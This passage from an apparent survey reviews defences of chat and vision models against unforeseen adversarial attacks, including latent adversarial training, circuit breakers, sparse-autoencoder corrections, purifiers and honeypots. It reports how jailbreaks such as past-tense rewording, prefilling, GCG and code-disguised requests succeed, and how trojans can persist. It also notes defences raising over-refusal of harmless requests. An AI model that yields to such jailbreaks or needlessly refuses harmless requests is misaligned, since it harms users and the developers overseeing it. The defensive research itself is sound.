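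The true classifier fits all the training examples, so it is a possible choice for c. The algorithm therefore cannot stop while h is wrong on accepted inputs that make up more than a fraction ε of the test set. Rejections of unaltered test inputs stay limited because these inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, which the algorithm never rejects. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

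With n training examples and n test inputs, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are both at most

√((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

For intervals, with 99% confidence, this is about 7.6% when n = 10,000 and about 0.9% when n = 1,000,000. The attacker may know the algorithm, the classifier h, the training data and the ordinary test inputs, and may replace any number of those test inputs with anything.

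However, the learner can reject all of the attacker's inputs. If the attacker replaces 30% of the test set, the total rejection rate can reach 37.6% in the example with n = 10,000. The error guarantee is also a rate, and it allows about 760 errors in that example. It would offer little protection against an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for ordinary learning. With n training examples, the error falls in proportion to 1/√n rather than roughly 1/n, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Noisy labels weaken the guarantee further. If the best classifier in the class errs 1% of the time, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections will both be below about 3.5%.

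They tested a simpler version on handwritten letters, training a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs and rejecting the test inputs it could clearly tell apart. The attacker found one misclassified example of each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 nearly identical copies of each. With a suitable threshold, the method had low rates of both error and rejection. SelectiveNet, an abstaining classifier that doesn't look at the test set, had a reported error rate of 76.8%, though this figure probably excludes the ordinary letters that made up half the test set. Repeated copies are unusually easy to spot, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't test it against varied attacks.

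### Computation and immediate answers

Rejectron depends on finding the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, which is computationally hard even for very simple classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, asked whether accepting or rejecting the whole test set at once is easier than deciding on each input separately. They proved that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient method for either task gives an efficient method for the other. Both tasks are therefore hard for linear classifiers, assuming a long-standing problem in learning theory is hard. They are no longer hard for linear classifiers if, before seeing the test set, the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

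Other methods save computation by assuming more about the data. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) requires polynomials that closely approximate the right classifier from above and below. Its bound on accepted errors is

λ_test + R × (λ_train + training error) + ε

where the λ's are the error rates of a reference classifier in the class, ε is the tolerance of the approximation, and R is a setting greater than 1. If R is 5 and all three error rates are 1%, the bound is 11% plus ε, so small errors in training can permit much larger ones under attack.

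A chat model can't wait for a large batch of requests before it answers. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a version of the problem in which inputs arrive one at a time, some from an attacker, and the learner must answer or abstain immediately. The learner has no clean training set to start from, because the earlier inputs may include the attacker's.

Early guarantees for this setting assumed that the learner knew the distribution of ordinary inputs, which *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) calls an important practical limitation. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (November 2026) gives guarantees without this assumption for every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the attacker chooses the injected inputs in advance. It also proves a matching limit on how far any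 learner can reduce both mistakes and unnecessary abstentions. Its results for an unknown distribution need a further restriction on the class when attackers adapt to the learner's answers.

### What replaces knowledge of the attack

Each approach replaces knowledge of the perturbation set with a different assumption.

| Approach | What the learner needs instead | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
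| Query a perfect attacker | A program that finds a successful change whenever one exists | All attacks within the program's perturbation set |
| Query an imperfect attacker | The same attack program that will be used later | Future attacks by that program |
| Update after each attack | Prompt detection and the right label | The total number of successful attacks |
| Limit variation | A link between variation under the training attack and the new one | The extra loss from the new attack |
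| Abstain | A large unlabelled test set, and permission to reject | The error rate on arbitrary inputs |

(Hu and colleagues' bound for reworded requests makes yet another assumption, that a generator closely matches the distribution of natural prompts.)

Past-tense requests show how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a developer trains a chat model on embedding noise without considering changes of tense. An attack program that searches only for embedding noise would not reveal the model's weakness to past-tense requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fixed this weakness by fine-tuning, and a developer who updates the model after each successful attack could do the same, but only after some attacks had worked. Limiting variation would help if features that are stable under embedding noise were also stable under a change of tense, but Dai and colleagues tested only images.

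Only abstention could deal with past-tense requests before anyone had identified them as an attack. If such requests were rare in training and common in use, the learner could detect the difference and decline to answer them. But it might also decline harmless questions about history. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections can be more frequent for groups that are poorly represented in the training data, which for a chat model could include speakers of low-resource languages.

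## Can perturbing a network's internal representations cover unlisted attacks?

Each hidden layer of a neural network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations. A past-tense request, a translation and an optimised string share few tokens, but if all three make a chat model comply with harmful requests, they may do so by producing similar activations in some layer. A developer could then train the model to behave well when those activations occur, without knowing which inputs produce them.

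Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They argue that there are far more possible inputs than features that matter for a task, and that later layers represent those features in a more compressed and abstract form. Searching activations should therefore find failures more easily than searching inputs. It can also reach activations that no real input produces. Casper and colleagues alter activations only in training, and don't expect real attackers to do so. They hope this training will make the model resist inputs nobody has identified.

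### A norm ball around the activations

Latent adversarial training splits the network at a chosen layer. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an answer. Training chooses the weights of both parts to minimise

average over examples of the maximum of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Ordinary adversarial training uses g(f(x + δ)) instead, so the two methods differ only in where they add the perturbation. Both bound the norm of δ and use PGD to search within that bound.

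The new ball covers an altered input x′ whenever f(x′) is within ε of f(x), however different the two inputs look. In the first worked example, shifting (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0) took the input outside the ℓ∞ ball. If f adds the three values, both inputs give 2, so the new ball covers the shift at any radius. It also covers (0, 0, 2), which gives 2 but may not mean the same thing. If f instead multiplied the first value by 100, a tiny change to that value could move f's output outside the ball. The ball's coverage therefore depends on f, which the developer doesn't control directly.

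The radius has no fixed meaning either, because f changes during training. Doubling the activations and halving the weights that g applies to them leaves every output the same but halves the effect of a given δ. Training could therefore reduce the loss by scaling up the activations, without making the model more robust to real inputs. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or choose on principle. They tried a distance measure that accounts for differences in scale between neurons, but it did not clearly change the results.

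### Images, text classification and text generation

Casper and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random noise in the hidden layer. They first implanted each model with trojans, which are hidden faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then fine-tuned the models with each method on data without the triggers.

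For each method, they saved many versions of the model, trained with different radii and for different lengths of time. They plotted each version's performance on ordinary inputs against its robustness and drew a curve through the best trade-offs. The table compares how much the two kinds of adversarial training enlarged the area under this curve. A figure of 68% means that latent training added 1.68 units of area for every unit added by ordinary adversarial training, not that accuracy rose by 68 points.

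| Task | Unlisted failure | Extra gain from latent training |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 18 held-out attacks | 68% |
| Classifying images | Trojans triggered by a patch | 68% |
| Classifying images | Trojans triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% |
| Classifying text | Adversarial texts written by people | 1.1% |
| Classifying text | Trojans | 1.0% |

The image experiment fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for one pass through the ImageNet training data. The 18 attacks came from the project behind ImageNet-UA, and none was a standard norm-bounded attack on pixels. Latent training produced every point on the best trade-off curve in all three image tests.

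In a ResNet-50, only an averaging step and a linear classifier come after the perturbed layer, so the attack resembles the linear case that one can solve by hand. Training against it mostly requires a wide margin between classes in the final features, which could explain the gain even if there are no shared failure states. Casper and colleagues chose the layer based on both clean and robust performance. If they measured robustness on the held-out attacks, the comparison is somewhat biased towards latent training.

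For text classification, they trained the language model DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise descriptions of people being injured. Ordinary adversarial training perturbed the embeddings, while latent training perturbed the third of 24 hidden layers. These points are close together in the network, which may be why the two methods' gains differed by only about 1%. Latent training was clearly better only among the versions that balanced clean and robust performance most evenly.

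The text-generation results were mixed. Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on desirable and undesirable text and implanted eight trojans, then fine-tuned it on desirable text alone while perturbing its fourth layer. They measured how thoroughly the model forgot the undesirable text and the trojans. On one dataset, latent training was better at removing trojans but no better at removing undesirable text. On the other, it was better at removing undesirable text but worse than embedding noise at removing trojans. This experiment didn't test jailbreaks.

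### Training that increased vulnerability

Norm-bounded training on pixels made most saved versions of the ResNet-50 more vulnerable to the held-out attacks. This seems to contradict Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that such training helps against these attacks. Casper and colleagues reply that the findings don't conflict, because some of their runs and saved versions did become more robust. Their reply reconciles the two findings but doesn't explain why most of their own runs became less robust. One reason may be that they fine-tuned an already trained network for only a short time.

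In the language model, each of the three methods, including latent training, strengthened the trojans under some settings. None of the fine-tuning data contained the triggers, so nothing in training directly opposed the faulty behaviour. Casper and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues had seen adversarial training entrench a trojan in a similar way. Latent training may therefore worsen a fault that it fails to reach.

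### Aiming the perturbation at a harmful answer

In the experiments above, the perturbation only had to make the right answer less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses targeted latent adversarial training, which optimises the perturbation to make a particular harmful answer more likely, as CAT does with embeddings. The model then learns to refuse despite the perturbation. The method perturbs the request's activations at four layers spread through the network, each with its own ℓ2 bound, chosen by trying different values.

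They combined it with refusal training and embedding noise. The table shows attack success rates for Llama3-8B. A prefilling attack supplies the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt, like GCG, optimises a string of tokens. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
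| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The safety training used plain harmful requests, so all five attacks were unseen during training. However, the Llama3 experiment had no version with embedding noise alone, so it doesn't show how much the latent noise contributed. The Llama2-7B experiment did include that version, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that adding latent noise gave the best average robustness. This method also needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. They could still jailbreak their Llama3 model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

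Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, later found a larger gap. They tested targeted latent training on three models against seven attacks. The training worked well against GCG and reasonably well against translated requests, but it reduced the judge's average harmfulness score under CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks, by only 12% to 15%. Hu and colleagues' DAT did little better. Targeted latent training also raised Llama-3's over-refusal on borderline harmless requests from 10% to 38%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 99.8% compliance with harmless requests, but on a different set, which GPT-4 had written in the style of their harmful requests.

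Chen and colleagues blame narrow training attacks. Each search optimises one perturbation towards one fixed answer, whereas real jailbreaks can lead a model to comply through role-play, code or another language. Their alternative learns many perturbations at an early layer, without a target answer, and measures the average shift c that each one causes at a later layer. It then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix [c₁, …, c_K], the sum of its singular values.

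The nuclear norm is larger when the shifts are large and different from one another. Two identical shifts of length 3 give a nuclear norm of about 4.2, while two perpendicular shifts of the same length give 6. Because each c is an average over many harmful requests, a perturbation also has to push most of them in a similar direction to produce a large norm.

This method reduced the CodeChameleon score by 63% to 73%. Some of its learned perturbations made the model answer in code, which may explain why it helped. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, the 64 most varied perturbations gave about the same robustness as all 512, so variety seems to matter more than number. Over-refusal on Llama-3 was 20%, half the rate for targeted training but twice the original model's. Training had included harmless requests from the same benchmark, so the true rate may be higher. The perturbations still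 have a fixed size, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding them explores only directions close to the original activations.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dispensed with the search for a worst perturbation. Their training data contain harmful answers, which the model should become unable to produce, and ordinary conversations, which it should handle as before. Let h₀ be the original model's activations on a text and h the trained model's. Training minimises

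a × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + b × ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term therefore turns the activations for harmful text until they are perpendicular to their original direction. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text in place. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. If the model later begins a harmful answer, its activations should move into the altered region, and the answer should turn into a refusal or nonsense.

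Zou and colleagues call the method "attack-agnostic" because the representation of a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack that produced it. The developer needs a list of harmful outputs instead of misleading inputs. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, R2D2 | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
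|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding changes | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. The method also cut compliance by 84% in a model that accepts images, under image noise of up to 32/255. Zou and colleagues had added harmful examples with images to that model's training data.

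The list of outputs can also have gaps. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, protection in the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the one used in training. They also restrict their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. An attack that only makes a model mislabel a picture wouldn't trigger the defence, because no label is harmful in itself.

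Later tests also found weaknesses against attacks on the inputs. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that embedding attacks with no size limit had a 100% success rate against circuit-breaker models. No user could type such embeddings, but Hu and colleagues' tests with text also broke a circuit-breaker model on 94% of requests. Cygnet, the model that red teams broke within about a day, combined circuit breakers with other controls on its representations. In Zou and colleagues' tests, attacks on Cygnet had an average success rate of 0.8%.

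*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that circuit breakers reduced the fluency of answers almost to zero on three of four models. However, the paper measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are meant to disrupt, so the result is little evidence of how they affect ordinary conversations. In the same study, latent adversarial training made three models safer than the paper's own method did, but once a model is trained, developers can't adjust how much usefulness it loses.

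### Aligning sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used these features to find and correct the effects of jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B:

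1. They gave the model about 10,000 jailbreak prompts from one dataset, and another language model judged which of them worked.
2. They calculated the average strength of each feature at the end of the prompts that had failed.
3. They fine-tuned the model's earlier layers to bring the features of successful prompts close to this average.

Successful prompts activated about ten of the 100 features most closely associated with success, while unsuccessful ones activated about five. Some difference was inevitable because Suresh and colleagues chose those features for their association with success. But successful prompts also activated more features overall, which fits the view that these prompts put the model into unusual states.

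On 1,988 new prompts, the training cut the jailbreak success rate from 46% to 7%. Over-refusal fell slightly, from 3.5% to 3.0%, and the MMLU score hardly changed. This is a much better balance than most of the methods above achieved, but the test was easier because the new prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and the main experiments included neither a different kind of attack nor an adaptive attacker.

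Suresh and colleagues also applied the method to questions about automatic speech transcripts, training the model to make its representation of a faulty transcript similar to that of the clean text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 58% on the transcripts, but also from 60% to 68% on clean text, so much of the gain may come from training on the task itself.

Assogba and colleagues tested transfer more directly. Their method, CC-Delta, compares the features of a harmful request on its own with those of the same request inside a jailbreak template. It selects the features that change consistently and shifts them back while the model runs. They selected features using five templates, then tested the method on another template, six attacks that rewrite the request, and PAIR.

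On all four models, CC-Delta gave a better balance of safety and usefulness against these unseen attacks than applying a similar shift to the raw activations. Its main drawback was that the models followed ordinary instructions less well. For any given setting, the correction amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations. Features that change under a few known attacks can help against others, but CC-Delta still needs those known attacks to find them.

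### Perceptual adversarial training

Internal representations can also provide a new way to measure changes to an input. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to train against every change that people can't see. They approximated this set with LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations two images produce in a network:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Here φ collects the activations from several layers, after rescaling them so that no layer dominates. Perceptual adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss over all images x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Unlike latent training, it perturbs the image itself, so every training example is a possible input.

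Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 human judgements of whether pairs of images looked the same. Across attacks, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Warping, recolouring and pixel noise that were about equally visible had similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. A moderate LPIPS ball can therefore include all of them, whereas an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball would have to be very large.

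The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The perceptual attack in the last column searches the LPIPS ball more thoroughly than the fast version used in training.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Any of the five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
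| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, but the model still had 32.5% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of them. Most of perceptual training's advantage over ℓ2 training was against attacks that warp or recolour images. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly better than training on the worst of the test attacks and took a quarter of the time.

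But the perceptual attack reduced accuracy to 2.4%, so the network was far from robust within its own perturbation set. The set also leaves out visible changes that preserve the right answer, such as a sticker on part of the picture. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of a real attacker who has to avoid visible changes.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, questioned whether the perceptual distance was responsible for the gains. The fast attack used in perceptual training doesn't enforce a strict limit. Instead, it subtracts a penalty for exceeding the allowed distance. Azizmalayeri and Rohban kept the idea of a penalty but replaced LPIPS with the ordinary ℓ2 norm, so their attack maximises

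L(f(x + δ), y) − λ‖δ‖₂

When λ follows the same schedule for every image, the attack makes larger changes to images the network classifies confidently and smaller ones to images it already gets wrong. At the maximum, λ is the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the size of the perturbation. If λ is 0.4, increasing the ℓ2 size by 0.5 raises the worst-case loss by about 0.2. This limit applies to any kind of attack, but only if its ℓ2 size is close to that of the training perturbations.

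At nearly equal clean accuracy, the ℓ2 version averaged 55.4% accuracy against unseen attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.4% for perceptual training. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the averages were 40.5% and 37.4%. Nearly two thirds of the CIFAR-10 gain came from JPEG attacks and random noise, and perceptual training was better against warping (45.3% versus 41.6%). These averages don't show which method would do better against an attacker who can choose the best attack for each image. They do suggest that the soft penalty contributed much of the benefit that Laidlaw and colleagues attributed to perceptual distance.

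### Are these methods perturbation-agnostic?

Latent and perceptual adversarial training still use a perturbation set, but define it in feature space rather than input space. The developer does not have to list warping or translation in advance, but both methods assume that an attacked input stays close to the original in the chosen features. Tramèr and colleagues' proof applies to these features too, since a distance that always matched meaning would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. An imperfect distance leaves out some changes that preserve the correct label or includes some that alter it.

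Circuit breakers come closer to perturbation-agnostic robustness because their training specifies no change to the input and no radius. They rely on the assumption that a harmful answer passes through internal states similar to those in the training data, whatever attack produced it. Successful attacks on circuit-breaker models show that this assumption doesn't always hold. Sparse-autoencoder alignment also has no radius, but it learns from collected jailbreaks, so its training data makes it less attack-agnostic than circuit breakers.

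The original hypothesis has only partial support. Latent training on plain requests protects against several unseen attacks, and features found with five templates help against rewritten requests. But if a few internal states caused most failures, targeted latent training should also have worked well against requests disguised as code. Chen and colleagues needed many different perturbations to reduce that weakness, which suggests that a model can comply with harmful requests through many internal states. If so, developers would have to cover internal states that they can't fully list, just as they can't fully list attacks.

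## What can be done about attacks that training misses?

If developers can't list every attack, some attacks will get past any training they choose. Developers can still clean or cross-check each input, retrain the model soon after a new attack appears, make its failures less useful to an attacker, or put filters around it. Each of these measures assumes something about attacks, and leaves ordinary users with slower service, less accurate results or refused requests.

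### Purifying the input

A purifier alters every input before it reaches the model, to remove anything an attacker may have added. The best-known purifier for images, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, which generates realistic pictures by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. DiffPure adds random noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's pattern, then runs the last few of these steps to restore a natural-looking picture.

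This method needs no norm or radius, but it relies on the attack making the input look less natural, as computed pixel noise does. A photograph of a misleading sign or a harmful request in fluent English is already a natural input, so there is nothing unnatural for a purifier to remove.

The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) explains that an attacker who knows how the purifier works can compute gradients through all its denoising steps and search for noise that survives them. One such attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

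The survey covers four similar defences for text and multimodal models. MaskPure, for example, hides random words and has a language model fill them in. CoDefend cleans the images given to a chat model and adds a learned prefix to the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published attack that computes gradients through any of the four, so their reported robustness was measured only against attackers who ignored the purifier.

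### Voting over several reconstructions

*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar et al., 2025) tests a purifier against an attacker who knows about it. The purifier protects ImageBind, an encoder that places images, text and other inputs in one embedding space. The attack adds faint noise to a picture to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated phrase. In the test system, an image generator draws a new picture from the embedding, and a classifier labels it.

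1. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it with some randomness, makes ten versions of the incoming picture.
2. The system processes each version separately and gives it a label.
3. The most common label becomes the final answer.

| Purifier | Attacker's label, attacked image | Right label, attacked image | Right label, clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 42% |
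| One VAE version | 0% | 22% | 43% |
| Vote over ten diffusion versions | 0% | 34% | 45% |
| Vote over ten VAE versions | 0% | 43% | 46% |

A single VAE version also achieves the fall from 62% to zero, and so does flipping the image left to right. The vote is useful because it recovers the right answer about as often as the undefended system gets it on clean images.

For the adaptive test, the attacker optimised the noise through the VAE for up to 3,000 steps. In most cases, the similarity between the picture's embedding and the target phrase stayed below 0.19, whereas successful attacks on the undefended system averaged 0.52. Akbarian and colleagues attribute this to the VAE disrupting gradients, which could also mean gradient masking. They describe no attack that averages gradients over the VAE's random choices, a technique that helped defeat the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence.

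The reported increase in running time is under 2%, because the VAE takes 0.3 seconds and the rest of the system takes 18 seconds. But this figure seems to count only the purifier, and the vote also requires the rest of the system to process ten pictures instead of one.

### Asking the question in several ways

A model that answers questions about images offers another way to cross-check, because the defender can vary the question and leave the image alone. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, do this without any training or access to the model's weights. PDA stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation:

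1. A language model that doesn't see the image writes five paraphrases of the question.
2. It splits each paraphrase into three simpler questions, such as whether an object is present or what colour it is.
3. The vision-language model answers all fifteen questions.
4. The language model combines each set of three answers into one, and the five resulting answers go to a majority vote.

Voting helps if the image noise misleads the model on some wordings but not others. If each of the five answers were wrong 30% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong about 16% of the time. If the five answers were always wrong together, the majority would still be wrong 30% of the time.

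The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA under PGD noise of 2/255. The questions come from VQA-v2, and the objects come from ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures. TeCoA and FARE are adversarially trained encoders.

| Defence | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
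| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

PDA matched or beat the trained encoders here without their loss of accuracy on clean questions. FARE, however, was better at captioning attacked images and, on the larger LLaVA, at recognising attacked objects (62.5% against 56.6%). PDA also raised accuracy on clean objects by 13 points, so some of its gain under attack probably comes from better questioning in general. The same caveat applies to its results on commercial models. With PDA, GPT-5's accuracy on questions about attacked images rose from 81% to 90%, but Xu and colleagues give no clean-image figures.

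They also tried adaptive attacks that average over PDA's random paraphrases, its random decompositions, or both. The lowest accuracy was 70% on questions and 53% on objects. Oddly, averaging over both worked no better than averaging over one, which suggests the attacker drew too few samples. The basic attack also seems weak. With noise of 8/255, the undefended LLaVA still answered 39% of questions correctly, whereas Malik and colleagues' attacks reduced its accuracy to 0% on their question sets at that budget. PDA may therefore be much less robust to a strong attacker than these figures suggest.

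PDA increases the time per image from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. A version that only paraphrases and votes takes 5.5 seconds and does as well on objects but not on questions. All the attacks added noise to images, so the results don't show whether PDA works against misleading words in a picture. If a whole scene is misleading, rewording the question may produce the same wrong answer every time.

### Updating the model after each new attack

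Developers can also accept that new attacks will succeed at first and try to limit how long they do. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) sets two limits on a model's loss under attack. The looser limit applies during a grace period after the defender discovers a new attack. After that, the model must meet the stricter limit for every known attack.

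In continual robust training, the developer first trains the model against one attack and then fine-tunes it whenever another appears. The difficulty is that fine-tuning on a new attack can undo robustness to the old ones. To reduce this forgetting, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to both stages:

adversarial loss + λ × the largest ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ over the permitted altered versions x′ of x

Here h gives the network's scores for the possible answers. The penalty resembles the 2022 variation penalty, but it compares an altered image with the original rather than with a second altered copy.

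A theorem motivates it. Apart from a small term for sampling error, the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is at most

M × (average largest score change under attack 1 + average largest score change under attack 2)

where M limits how fast the loss changes with the scores. Neither perturbation set has to contain the other, as the 2022 bound required. The earlier linear classifier shows how loose the new bound can be. With ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.5, the largest score changes are 1.2 and 2, so the bound is 3.2, while the losses actually differ by 0.8.

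The main experiment introduced four attacks on CIFAR-10 one after another: ℓ2 noise, warping (StAdv), ℓ∞ noise and recolouring. When the network was then trained on warped images alone, its accuracy under ℓ2 noise fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty, it fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

The table shows accuracy after all three updates. "All known attacks" means that each batch of images uses one known attack, and the attacks that currently cause the most errors are used most often.

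| Attacks used in each update | No attack | ℓ2 | Warping | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| Newest attack, with penalty | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |
| All known attacks | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| All known attacks, with penalty | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

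The penalty reduces forgetting, but it doesn't replace training on old attacks. Even with the penalty, a network trained only on the newest attack lost more than half of its robustness to warping over the next two updates.

The updates added little overall protection. Before any of them, the network trained on ℓ2 noise with the penalty already classified 31.3% of images correctly under all four attacks, compared with 1.2% for ordinary ℓ2 training. Three updates raised the first figure to 34.9%. Most of the gain against the later attacks therefore came from the first stage of training, before the network was trained on them.

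Each update took about three hours. Retraining from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image took 61 hours and gave slightly better protection (37.4%). Retraining on randomly chosen attacks took 13 hours and gave 30.8%. On the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, retraining from scratch worked better than updating.

Accuracy for ordinary users falls slightly, from 91.2% with plain ℓ2 training to 87.6% after the last update. The larger problem is that somebody has to notice the new attack and write a program that reproduces it, and attackers can use it in the meantime. The method also assumes that a single network can resist all the attacks at once, but nearly two thirds of the images were still vulnerable to at least one.

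### Making failures less useful

*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from computer security, where a honeypot is a fake target that wastes an attacker's time, to chat models. Here, honeypots are answers that stay on the topic of a harmful request and look harmful to an automated judge but contain no usable instructions. The training makes both honeypots and harmful answers unlikely, but keeps honeypots more likely than harmful answers. An attack that gets past the model's refusals should then produce a less useful answer.

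For each harmful request, the preference part of the loss is

−log σ(β × (s(honeypot) − s(harmful answer) − m))

where s is the average log probability per token, m is the gap that training aims for, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. It works like the second term of SafeMLLM's loss, with the honeypot in place of the refusal.

Most automated judges could barely tell the harmful training answers from the honeypots. A group of them flagged 93.3% of the harmful answers and 90.6% of the honeypots. On a scale of 0 to 4 for usefulness in causing harm, human raters gave the harmful answers an average of 3.38 and the honeypots 1.50. Some honeypots could therefore still help someone cause harm. A stronger judge, instructed to look for practical guidance, found some in 36.1% of them.

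Simko and colleagues added honeypots to circuit breakers and to a simpler defence that lowers the probability of harmful answers to a threshold. They attacked the defences by optimising extra embeddings and by using an adaptive attacker, a language model that learns by reinforcement which rewritten prompts succeed. The table shows attack success rates without and with honeypots. The first two columns of results average several judges, and the last counts only answers that the stronger judge found practically useful.

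| Model and defence | Embedding attack | Adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker, useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, threshold | 51.6% → 30.6% | 78.6% → 59.9% | 58.1% → 32.2% |
| Llama-3 8B, circuit breakers | 51.8% → 46.5% | 47.4% → 54.6% | 12.7% → 20.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B, threshold | 33.1% → 25.9% | 74.0% → 53.0% | 59.5% → 39.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B, circuit breakers | 45.8% → 32.6% | 72.8% → 55.1% | 44.4% → 8.3% |

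Honeypots helped in seven of the eight comparisons. The adaptive attacker is the fairer test, because the researchers chose honeypot settings by how well those settings worked against embedding attacks. The one exception was Llama-3 with circuit breakers, where they reused such a setting against the adaptive attacker. When attacks still succeeded, human raters also found the responses less useful. On Qwen-3 with circuit breakers, the average score fell from 1.95 to 0.84.

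A weak preference for honeypots can work better than a strong one. In one experiment, a strong preference raised the rate of harmful answers from 58% to 66% but lowered the share of those answers that were practically useful from 58% to 43%. Multiplying the two rates gives useful answers to roughly 34% of requests without the preference and 29% with it. A weak preference reduced this to about 25%.

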